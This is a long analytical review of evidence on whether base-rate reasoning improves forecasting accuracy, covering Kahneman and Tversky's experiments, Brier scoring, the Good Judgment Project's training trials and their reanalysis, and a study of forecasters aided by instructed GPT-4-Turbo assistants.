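# Evidence that starting from base rates improves forecasting accuracy

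## What the advice claims and how it can be tested

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind, called the reference class, in which some event happened. If 12 of a country's last 60 budgets passed late, those 60 budgets are the reference class and the base rate for a late budget is 20%. Writers on forecasting commonly advise people to find the base rate first and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case at hand. Some courses for forecasters teach this, and planners of railways and other large projects use a more formal version. Researchers have used quite different methods to test whether following the advice makes forecasts more accurate.

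Taking the outside view of a case means judging it by how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means judging it from its own details. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells a story about the difference from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who belonged to a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Then a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams he had known. He said that about 40% of them had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this all along but had ignored it in his own guess. The team pressed on and finished eight years later. The story illustrates the idea well, but it is a single case, and people retell it because of how it ended.

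### Where the advice comes from

The advice goes back to experiments that Kahneman ran with Amos Tversky. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they gave 171 people short personality sketches of men who were either engineers or lawyers. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other the reverse. For each sketch, the subjects estimated the probability that the man was an engineer.

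The make-up of the pool should have affected the answers considerably. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior odds with new evidence, a sketch that warrants 50% in the pool with few engineers warrants 84% in the pool with many. The two groups' average answers were 50% and 55%. One sketch, of an able and well-liked man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, and the median answer was 50% in both groups. When the subjects had no sketch, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. This shows that they understood how to use the base rate but stopped using it once they had a description, even if it was uninformative.

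Graduate students in psychology made the same mistake about "Tom W.", a tidy, unsociable student with a taste for science fiction. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. They relied on the sketch even though their median guess was that predictions from personality tests of this sort would be right 23% of the time.

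Four years after diagnosing the problem, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a remedy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They separated "singular" information, about the case itself, from "distributional" information, about how similar cases came out. They called reliance on singular information an internal approach to prediction; the phrase "inside view" appears in later work such as Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. Their remedy had five steps. The expert picks a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive guess about the case, judges how predictable such cases are, and then moves the guess toward the class average, by more when such cases are less predictable.

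Their example was a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. Suppose that, given two manuscripts, the publisher picks the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives a rough predictability index of 0.6, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect foresight. The corrected forecast is 0.6 of the way from the average to the publisher's guess, or 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

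That formula gives the same result whether one starts from the average and moves up or starts from the guess and moves down. The case for *starting* with the base rate is psychological. People who adjust a first number tend to stay too close to it, a bias known as anchoring, so it probably helps if that number is sensible.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedures, and that attention to past outcomes does not guarantee accuracy, though it gives some protection against wildly unrealistic predictions. They also thought that some problems have hardly any useful precedents, such as, in 1977, the demand for nuclear energy in 2000. The experiments showed that people neglect base rates that a researcher gives them, which does not establish that forecasters become more accurate when they look for base rates themselves, on real questions where nobody supplies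 the right one.

### Scoring a forecast

To check that further step one needs a measure of accuracy. Most of the research uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, take the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), square it, and add up the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. (A common variant, which Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, uses, counts only one of the two outcomes, so its scores are half as large.)

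Suppose an event happens in 20% of comparable periods, and a forecaster says 20%. If the event happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28. If it does not, the score is (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08. Over many periods the event happens one time in five, so the average is 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32. Other forecasts do worse:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average over many periods |
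|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.805 | 0.005 | 0.365 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average score is 2p(1 − p) + 2(f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term. The second is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it grows with the square of the error. This is why Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, could show that anyone who must give the same forecast every time scores best by giving the event's relative frequency.

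Calibration and resolution both affect a forecaster's score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they call 20% likely will happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Someone who says 20% every time in the example above has perfect calibration but no resolution. Another forecaster might be able to tell quiet periods, when the true chance is 5%, from tense ones, when it is 35%. If each kind makes up half the periods, saying 5% and 35% accordingly is just as well calibrated and lowers the average score from 0.32 to 0.275. The improvement is entirely in resolution, and it comes from knowing something about the particular case.

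The calculations in the table hold only if the reference class is right and the forecaster knows nothing else, and neither can be safely assumed. If the true chance in some period has risen to 60%, a forecaster who sticks to 20% will average 0.80 and would have done better to say 50%. Brier published ten real forecasts of rain that show how much other information can help. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20%, as if from slightly misleading climate records, would have scored 0.44. The forecaster's own varied probabilities scored 0.19. Information about each occasion therefore improved the score far more than correcting the base rate would have. Political forecasters rarely have anything as good as a weather map, so the balance may be different for them, but the example is a reason to treat the base rate only as a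 starting point.

### A question that went wrong

A single question is weak evidence of whether a forecasting method works, as a case from the Good Judgment Project shows. The project was a university team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. On September 1, 2011, forecasters were asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that the best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a confrontation. Less than three weeks before the deadline, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Teams whose members had taken the project's training, which covered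 reference classes among other things, scored worse on the question on average (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31).

The trained group was right to go lower, even though it scored worse. If such clashes occur at a steady rate, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 4% with twenty days left. A forecaster who followed that curve exactly would have averaged a score of around 1.55 by the day of the killing, worse than either group, but about 0.03 had the year ended peacefully. The untrained individuals may have scored better because they updated more slowly or started higher. The groups differed in teamwork as well as training, so no one could have told from even a large gap in scores which was responsible.

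This kind of bad luck is inherent in forecasting unlikely events. Suppose the true probability is 20%, and two of the forecasters in the table say 20% and 5%. On average, the event doesn't happen on four questions out of five, and the forecaster who said 5% scores better on those. The forecaster who said 20% makes up the loss only when the event happens. After ten independent questions, the worse forecaster is still ahead 38% of the time, and after a hundred, about one time in forty. The sponsors therefore used a cumulative Brier score over more than 200 questions (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting tournaments*).

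Neither a quiet period nor a violent one proves whether a forecast's probability was right. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open later ran two similar questions about deadly clashes between China and its neighbors, one opened in 2018 and the other in 2022, each covering about a year. Both resolved "No". Someone who had forecast 1% would have looked very accurate both times but could still have badly underestimated the risk.

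### Which past cases count

Another difficulty is that the question named the South and East China Seas, but the Associated Press (2011) placed the stabbing in the Yellow Sea. It also reported that no fight between Chinese fishermen and the South Korean coast guard had killed anyone since 2008. A forecaster who counted only clashes of that sort would have found a rate of about one in nine four-month periods, whereas the best forecasters' broader count gave one in five. Neither count is wrong, but they answer slightly different questions, and it was not obvious in September which one forecasters were being asked.

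A better-known example is the belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, point out that the intelligence assessments never discussed a base rate, and they calculate what it might have been. Eight of the world's 194 countries had or probably had nuclear weapons, which is about 4% (the paper says less than 4%, which fits only the seven that acknowledged having them). Including chemical and biological weapons gives 26 of 194, or 13%. Looking only at the Middle East gives 3 of 18, or 17%.

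Two changes have quadrupled the figure. The first widened the event from nuclear weapons to any weapon of mass destruction, and the second narrowed the class. Chang and colleagues themselves describe the relevant rate as that of countries *moving* from having no such weapons to having them within a given time, which differs from the share of countries that have them. The class could also be narrowed further, to countries that, like Iraq in the 1980s, had used chemical weapons. Very few countries have that history, and their rate is presumably well above 17%.

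Kahneman and Tversky recognized that choosing a reference class involves a trade-off. To predict a book's sales, one could look at the same author's earlier books, at books on the same topic, or at hardcover novels in general. A broad class provides plenty of data about things that may not be very alike, while a narrow class provides a closer comparison but so few cases that the new book could easily fall outside the range seen before. They offered no rule for settling this trade-off beyond judgment. The philosopher Levi (2010) makes a related distinction in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, between being required to set one's probability equal to a base rate and being permitted to.

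The Iraq exercise is still useful. Policymakers treated the weapons as a certainty, and 4%, 13% and 17% are all so far from certainty that any of them should have made an analyst ask what evidence could justify the difference. A rough reference class is enough for that, but not for deciding between 13% and 17%, and much of forecasting skill lies in distinctions of about that size. Like the curriculum, Iraq is also a case that someone chose already knowing the answer.

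### Three claims

"Start from the base rate" thus bundles together claims that could be true or false separately, and that need different evidence.

One claim is that people forecast better after learning to use base rates, among other things. To test this, researchers can randomly assign people to take a course or not, then score everyone's forecasts on the same large set of real questions. If those who took the course score better, that is good evidence that the course works but little evidence for any single lesson, since the same course may also teach people to average several estimates or to beware of overconfidence.

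A stronger claim is that the base-rate step itself causes the gain. A proper test would compare groups that differ only in that step. Showing that forecasts which mention base rates score well is not enough, because people may use base rates mostly on questions where good ones are easy to find, and those questions may be easier anyway. Chang and colleagues say that they designed their training to win a tournament, and they leave isolating its principles to later research.

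The remaining claim is that planners can make cost and duration estimates for construction and other projects more accurate by correcting them with the record of similar finished projects. This practice is called reference-class forecasting. A planner can apply the correction mechanically to someone else's estimate, so the method can work even if nobody's judgment improves. The test is whether corrected estimates are closer to the final figures than uncorrected ones, in projects outside the record used for the correction.

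## The Good Judgment Project training experiments

The first claim, that people forecast better after a course that includes base rates, has been tested on an unusually large scale. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments on world politics and economics. Five university groups entered, and each recruited its own forecasters. The Good Judgment Project did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after the second year. Its success is weak evidence for the training, because the project also put people in teams, singled out its best forecasters and combined forecasts with statistical algorithms. The experiments that the project ran on its own volunteers provide better evidence.

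### How the tournaments worked

Mellers and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Participants needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. They were 83% male and mostly American, with an average age of 36. Those who answered at least 25 questions in a year received $150 or $250, regardless of accuracy.

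IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before January 2012. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) explain in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that the agency tried to avoid events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. The tournament therefore left out many of the questions on which a base rate alone would produce a fairly accurate forecast.

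The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to training, but the forecasters chose which questions to answer and when. A forecast stood until the forecaster changed it or the question closed, and it received a Brier score for each day it stood. Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event never happens. Someone who says 25% on the first day and drops to 10% on the sixth scores 0.125 for five days and 0.02 for five days, an average of 0.0725. Someone who first answers on the sixth day and says 10% averages 0.02. The second forecaster gets a better score without showing more skill, because their average leaves out the days when everyone knew less.

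People could also score well by picking easy questions, so the researchers standardized the scores. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives the formula, which subtracts the average score on a question from a person's score on it, then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.20, a score of 0.20 becomes −0.5, and lower is still better. Standardizing adjusts for the difficulty of the question but not for the date on which a person answered it.

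The project's leaderboards gave people another reason to be selective about which questions they answered. A forecaster working alone who skipped a question received the median score of others in the same group, so answering made sense only when the forecaster expected to beat the median. Moore and colleagues excluded these filled-in scores from their results, but forecasters still had this incentive when choosing questions.

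### What the training taught

Trainees took an online module of 45 minutes to an hour before they made any forecasts, and could go back to it during the year. In the first year its lessons went by the acronym CHAMP. By the third year the project had expanded it to CHAMPS KNOW, as Chang and colleagues describe:

| Letter | CHAMP | CHAMPS KNOW |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
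| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Averaging | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortem analysis |
| S | | Select the right questions to answer |
| K | | Know the power players and their preferences |
| N | | Norms and protocols of institutions |
| O | | Other perspectives should inform forecasts |
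| W | | Wildcards, accidents and black swans |

The project called reference classes "comparison classes" in its training. Only the lessons on comparison classes and models remained throughout, so the experimental treatment differed slightly each year. In Year 2 the project merged probability training with scenario training, a competing module on assumptions and possible futures, and added graphics and more quizzes. In Year 3 it added the political lessons and told people to look for questions on which they had an advantage. In Year 4 it replaced that advice with a lesson on choosing how much effort to spend on each question.

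The module also gave people some practice. Moore and colleagues mention a knowledge test in which trainees stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how often they had been right.

### The first two years

Year 1 began with 1,593 people who gave probabilities directly and 653 who traded in prediction markets, which Mellers and colleagues did not analyze in their paper. The people who gave probabilities directly were divided among nine groups. They received probability training, scenario training or no training, and worked alone, alone but able to see the distribution of others' forecasts, or in a team of up to 25. In Year 2, 943 people gave probabilities. The project put 60 of them, the previous year's top performers, in elite teams. The rest either received training or did not, and worked either alone or in ordinary teams.

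People with probability training had better standardized scores in both years. If training made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The Year 2 result may understate the benefit, because some people in the untrained group had taken scenario training the year before.

Mellers and colleagues also broke down the raw Brier scores by when people made their forecasts, using questions that stayed open for at least a month:

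| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, teams, untrained | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
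| Year 2, teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The researchers had thought that training might help most in the first week, when there is little news and forecasters could make good use of several reference classes. The Year 1 results fit this moderately well, at least for teams, but the Year 2 results do not. In Year 2, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week (0.40 against 0.38), and the overall effect of training was statistically significant only in the middle two weeks. The first-week gap could easily be noise, but the early advantage expected from base rates did not reliably appear.

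The table also bears on the later dispute over timing. In Year 1, the timing of a forecast mattered much more than training. Untrained people working alone scored better in the last week (0.31) than trained people working alone did in the first (0.40).

Training improved both calibration and resolution. The evidence on resolution was strong in both years (p < .001), while the results for calibration were close to the usual 5% threshold. Moore and colleagues, who analyzed three years of data and included everyone who had made at least one valid forecast, emphasized calibration more than resolution. Among people working alone, training lowered average confidence in the outcome they thought most likely from 64.9% to 63.5%, and the share of those outcomes that came true rose from 60.7% to 61.5%. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and success, fell from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 for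 people working alone and from 2.8 to 0.7 in teams.

These findings are compatible because the success rate depends only on which outcome a person favors. A forecaster who goes from 70% to 85% on the questions they have right, and from 70% to 55% on the ones they have wrong, gains a lot of resolution but keeps the same success rate. Resolution also goes up when people forecast later or stick to questions with obvious answers, so it isn't clear that the whole gain reflects better judgment.

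### Four years of results

Chang and colleagues followed the experiment to its end. Their figures appear to cover only people who worked alone:

| Year | Untrained people | Their mean Brier score | Trained people | Their mean Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

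The paper's abstract gives a range of 6 to 11%, which doesn't match the 12% for Year 2. The two groups' figures also seem to be swapped in the text on Year 4. As printed, they would mean that training made people worse. The table is almost certainly right, because 119 of that year's untrained forecasters were newcomers, so the untrained group must have had more than 102 members.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50. Both groups scored closer to that than to a perfect score, so a drop of 0.04 is a fair part of the improvement people made over always answering 50%. If the standardized scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person beat about 73% of untrained people in Year 2 and about 61% in Year 4. That is impressive for an hour of training, though many untrained forecasters still did better than many trained ones.

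Two features of the comparison weaken the protection that random assignment gives. The first is that Chang and colleagues counted only people who had tried more than 30 questions in the year, because they thought the rest had probably not taken the task seriously. But people met or missed that minimum after the training, and Mellers and colleagues found that trained people attempted fewer questions in Year 1. If the groups working alone began that year at about the average size of 177, the rule removed about 25 untrained people and nearly 60 trained ones. The trained people who remained may therefore have been more dedicated. This is less of a concern in Year 2, when each group began with a little over 200 people, nearly all of them passed the minimum, and the gain was the largest of the four years.

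Most people who returned went back into the same group, so the four years are not four separate experiments. In Year 2, 301 of the 399 participants were returning. Some of those in the training group had now taken two versions of the course, and people put off by the training had had a chance to leave.

Newcomers provide a cleaner test. Their scores improved by 10% in Year 2 (p = .07), 3% in Year 3 (p = .30) and 7% in Year 4 (p = .06). None of these differences was significant at the 5% level, but the groups were small, with as few as 44 people, and all three differences were in the same direction. A rough pooling of the three, weighted by their precision, gives an advantage of about 0.07 on the standardized scale with a standard error of about 0.03, which chance alone would rarely produce. The newcomers' results suggest a real effect, perhaps somewhat smaller than the headline figures.

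### The dispute over skill and strategy

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) reanalyzed the data from the first two years and reached a much less favorable conclusion. It argues that the original analysis failed to separate forecasting ability from how people participated in the tournament.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. On an exam, two students with equal marks may not be equally able if they answered different questions. An item response model therefore estimates the students' ability and the properties of the questions together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

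1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With one more unit of ability, the chance is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2. A question with a low value of a teaches the examiner little about anyone.

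When researchers apply item response theory (IRT) to forecasts, they score each answer by how close the stated probability came to the outcome, instead of marking it correct or incorrect. Bo and colleagues (2017) argued in *An IRT forecasting model* that such models are needed because forecasters tend to choose topics they know or questions that look easy, which improves their average scores. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used a version that also accounts for how close a question was to being resolved when someone made a forecast.

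Hauenstein and colleagues treated strategy as a characteristic of the forecaster. By Mellers's account, their model gave each forecaster an underlying level of ability and two other traits, one for choosing questions and one for timing, all inferred from the person's choices and scores. Of the models they compared, those that fitted the data best included at least one of the two strategy traits. They found that, depending on the model, the effects of training and teamwork on estimated ability shrank, largely disappeared or changed direction.

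A group can have better scores but less ability if it makes more of its forecasts late in a question, when scores tend to be better. In Year 1, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 in the first week of a question and 0.31 in the last. Someone of that standard who makes half their forecasts in each of those weeks will average 0.375. If training leads them to make three quarters of their forecasts in the last week, the average falls to about 0.34, an improvement of 9% with no gain in ability. If the trained group instead averaged 0.36 with that timing, it would still beat the untrained group, but by less than its timing would predict, so the model would estimate its ability as lower.

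The numbers in this example are real, but the shift in timing is invented, and the two sides disagree about whether anything like it happened. Item response models do not produce such reversals by themselves. When Bo and colleagues applied theirs to the project's data, allowing for the difficulty and discrimination of the questions, the estimates of expertise correlated highly with ordinary Brier scores. The adjustments for strategy presumably changed the result.

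Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills accurate forecasters must have, "not bugs but features". She also describes Hauenstein and colleagues as finding that training and teams did harm. That is a stronger claim than their own summary, which includes a reversal as only one of several results.

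Mellers and colleagues also controlled for timing in the 2014 paper. They added the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question to their statistical model, and the effect of training remained significant in both years. In ten of the twelve comparisons between trained and untrained people in the table above, the trained group did better at the same stage of a question, so a tendency to forecast later is unlikely to explain the whole gain. These comparisons do less to rule out an effect of question choice, because the scores in the table are not standardized. Even standardizing them would not fully solve the problem if people chose questions on which they personally had an advantage.

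Neither side's adjusted comparisons are as reliable as the original randomized comparison, because people chose their questions and dates after the training, which may have influenced those choices. Chang and colleagues found, for instance, that trained people in Year 1 made more forecasts per question (1.58 against 1.35), and that this accounted for a small part of their advantage. Adjusting for such behavior removes part of the training's effect from the estimate. It can also introduce bias, because trained and untrained people who behave alike may differ in other ways.

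Mellers's reply is persuasive about whether the course helps people do well in a tournament like this one. Commentators and investors also benefit from learning to stay out of subjects they don't understand. The reply is less persuasive about timing, because a forecast is less useful when the answer is nearly known. Intelligence analysts, whom IARPA ran the tournaments to help, often have to answer assigned questions by set dates. The quantity that Hauenstein and colleagues tried to estimate is therefore the relevant one for analysts, but the tournaments were badly suited to measuring it.

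### Testing it again

Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with her critics to settle the matter. Everyone would forecast every event within the same period, while the researchers varied training and teamwork. If trained people still forecast more accurately, neither question choice nor late forecasting could be the reason, and researchers would not need a model to rule them out. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School lists the plan as a funded proposal, but no results appear to have been published yet. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect like the one in Year 4, the experiment would need about 200 people in each group if scores varied as much as they did then, and several times more if strategy accounts for half of the effect.

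There is little evidence from outside the project. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, ran a tournament in one EU country from November 2016 to July 2017. Of the 314 people who registered, 195 answered nearly all of its 14 questions, as the organizers had encouraged, which partly answers the objection about question choice. But the study tested an additional 20 minutes of training on structured methods of judgment, on top of the Good Judgment Project's 40 minutes, and did not compare trained with untrained people. The outcome of interest was how many "superforecasters", or top performers, the tournament identified. Katsagounos and colleagues describe the evidence that the extra training helped as preliminary, and 14 questions are very few for telling good forecasters from lucky ones.

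Within the Good Judgment Project, trained people again forecast better than untrained people on new questions each year and, less certainly, among new recruits. But Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who led the project, co-wrote all three of the favorable papers discussed above, which draw on overlapping sets of forecasters. Katsagounos and colleagues did not repeat the basic comparison. A replication would require another team to randomly assign people to this course or no course, then have them all answer the same questions at the same time.

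## Whether base rates themselves produce the gain

The Good Judgment Project's course taught reference classes and several other lessons in the same hour, so even a flawless replication would show only that the course as a whole works. Some lessons may also work only in combination. For example, a person who looks for base rates but never averages estimates might rely on one badly chosen reference class and forecast worse than before.

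The obvious experiment, which the project did not run, would give one group the full course and another the same course without the lesson on comparison classes. The supplement to the paper by Moore and colleagues includes the Year 2 training, so a researcher could build the shortened version. Finding enough forecasters would be harder. Among people working alone in Year 2, those with training outperformed those without it by about 0.6 standard deviations, and two groups of 45 would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. If base rates accounted for a fifth of that effect, each group would need about 1,100 people for the same chance of detecting it, more than the total number who gave probabilities that year.

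### A course without reference classes

Year 1 offered a rougher comparison, because some forecasters took scenario training instead of probability training. Chang and colleagues list the scenario lessons, which do not include reference classes, under the acronym QUEST: question views, use plausible best and worst cases, explore assumptions, consider several of them, and take heed of biases. Trainees learned to keep their probabilities coherent, to identify what might cause an event, and to set a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

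Chang and colleagues found that scenario training did just as well as probability training, improving scores by 11% over no training, compared with 10%. But Mellers and colleagues analyzed the same year and found that probability training was better (p = .026).

The two analyses covered different people. Chang and colleagues' sample, apparently limited to people who worked alone and tried more than 30 questions, had 119 people with probability training and 113 with scenario training. Mellers and colleagues compared about 1,055 people, including members of teams and people who worked alone but could see others' forecasts. Subtracting their average Brier scores shows how far probability training was ahead of scenario training in each setting:

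| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Teams | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The modules' results differed least among people working alone, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Chang and colleagues' sample was also too small to rank the modules. Within its margin of error, probability training could have been better by 0.05 on the standardized scale, about 40% of its 0.12 advantage over no training.

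The larger sample is better evidence, but scenario training did well there too. If the groups were similar in size and spread, Mellers and colleagues' test statistics imply that scenario training produced roughly 60% of the gain from probability training. So a course that did not list reference classes among its lessons provided most of the benefit. The other 40% cannot all be attributed to base rates either, since probability training also taught averaging and extrapolation.

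This comparison also lacks the early advantage expected from reference classes. The lead over scenario training averaged about 0.02 in the first week and 0.035 later. Because these differences are small and the numbers are rounded, they are only slight evidence against the idea that base rates produce the gain.

On the other hand, scenario training may have taught something similar to using base rates. Mellers and colleagues mention that it warned people against overpredicting change. Over a few months, most governments survive and most disputed treaties stay unsigned, so forecasters who heed that warning will often lower their probabilities as they would if they used a base rate, without counting any past cases. If so, the comparison understates how much base rates contribute. The project merged the two modules in Year 2, so its later results don't show the separate effect of each.

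### What forecasters reported using

In Year 4 the project gave trained forecasters check boxes for marking which CHAMPS KNOW principles lay behind each written explanation. They wrote 6,714 explanations and marked at least one principle on 69% of them. Chang and colleagues then averaged the scores of the forecasts that went with the explanations (lower is better):

| Principle marked | Explanations | Mean score |
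|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| Any of the ten | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters (no boxes) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

They also ran an analysis of variance to estimate how each principle relates to accuracy, controlling for the other principles. Using comparison classes was associated with better scores (p < .001), while using post-mortems and considering other perspectives were associated with worse ones. The remaining seven principles had no significant association with accuracy.

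This is the most direct evidence in favor of base rates from the tournaments. But the forecasters, not the project, decided when to use a comparison class and when to say so. Chang and colleagues recognize this problem with post-mortems, which probably look harmful because people conduct them after a forecast has gone wrong. Similarly, forecasters may cite comparison classes mostly where history offers a good one.

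The objection about easy questions is less serious if the scores allow for the difficulty of the questions. Chang and colleagues label the scores as standardized, but standardized scores should average about zero, and every figure in the table is positive. However, they cannot be ordinary Brier scores, which lie between 0 and 2 and so cannot have a variance above 1, because the analysis of variance implies a variance of about 3.2. The scores were evidently standardized in some way, which weakens the objection, although it is unclear why the averages are so high. A variance of 3.2 also means a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the gap between 0.17 and 0.42 is only about a seventh of a standard deviation.

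Standardizing by question doesn't adjust for differences between people. Good forecasters may simply prefer to use base rates, and a few of them could have written many of the 580 explanations. If the explanations came from the 102 trained people in that year's main comparison, about 78 of them wrote an average of more than 80 each. Chang and colleagues treated every explanation as independent, which makes the p-values too small.

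Even if the association is entirely causal, it is hard to attribute the whole gain to base rates. Leaving out the 580 explanations shrinks the gap between trained and untrained forecasters by only about a quarter. Some forecasters presumably used base rates without ticking the box, so base rates may have contributed more than this. Chang and colleagues designed the principles to work together, and they write that it would be premature to credit comparison classes alone.

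Ticking boxes may partly reflect diligence, because careful people probably tick more of them, whether or not a ticked box indicates that a particular forecast is more accurate. In the appendix to another Good Judgment Project study, on whether to judge forecasters by their reasoning or their results, people who marked more principles per explanation were more accurate, by 0.040 on a rescaled Brier score for each additional principle. In Chang and colleagues' table, however, explanations with no box ticked scored slightly better than those with one or more.

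The same appendix gives an example of a useful explanation. A forecaster put the chance of a no-fly zone over Syria at 15%, because it would take hundreds of aircraft, cost about a billion dollars a month and lack a United Nations mandate. Another forecaster read this and lowered their own estimate from 30% to 15%, and no such zone followed. The first forecaster mentioned Libya, Iraq and Bosnia only to make a legal point, and never stated how often proposed no-fly zones go ahead. They may have had a base rate in mind or reached 15% entirely from the details of the case.

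In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) studied discussions among the project's teams using a statistical method that sorts text by topic. Teams that reasoned more explicitly about probabilities were more accurate. But reasoning about probabilities includes much more than consulting base rates, and better teams may have done it for reasons that also improved their forecasts in other ways.

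### Experiments on the outside view

Only an experiment can show whether base rates themselves produce the gain. Chang and colleagues cite several earlier works, including Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), for the view that teaching reference-class forecasting reduces base-rate neglect more than warning people about it does. They also cite Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report, which proposed a procedure without testing it. Reducing neglect does not guarantee more accuracy, because a person can give full weight to the wrong base rate.

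Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, came closer to varying the outside view itself. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. Everyone could consult a chatbot, and two groups had versions of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers instructed one version to start with reference classes and base rates and then adjust, and gave it other advice drawn from successful forecasters. They instructed the other never to consider base rates, comparison classes or track records. A control group had a weaker model instructed not to forecast.

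When the researchers asked the two assistants for forecasts directly, the one with good instructions was closer on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 20%, while the one with bad instructions overestimated it by 471%. The accuracy of the people who used them differed far less. Measured in units of the control group's spread, the average error was 0.68 with the good assistant, 0.64 with the bad one and 0.89 in the control group. The difference between the two groups that used an assistant could easily be due to chance (p = .391).

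One question strongly affected this result. It asked for the computing speed of the Bitcoin network, an enormous number that some participants may have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant pushed people toward much higher answers, which happened to be right. Without that question, the average error was 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the bad one (p = .024). Schoenegger and colleagues give a plausible reason for leaving it out, but they decided this after seeing the data.

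Even the more favorable figure provides little evidence about base rates because the experiment, like the training trials, changed several things at once. The bad assistant had instructions to ignore base rates, take extreme positions, admit no uncertainty and present only the evidence on its own side. Any of these could have made its advice worse.

### Instructions to language models

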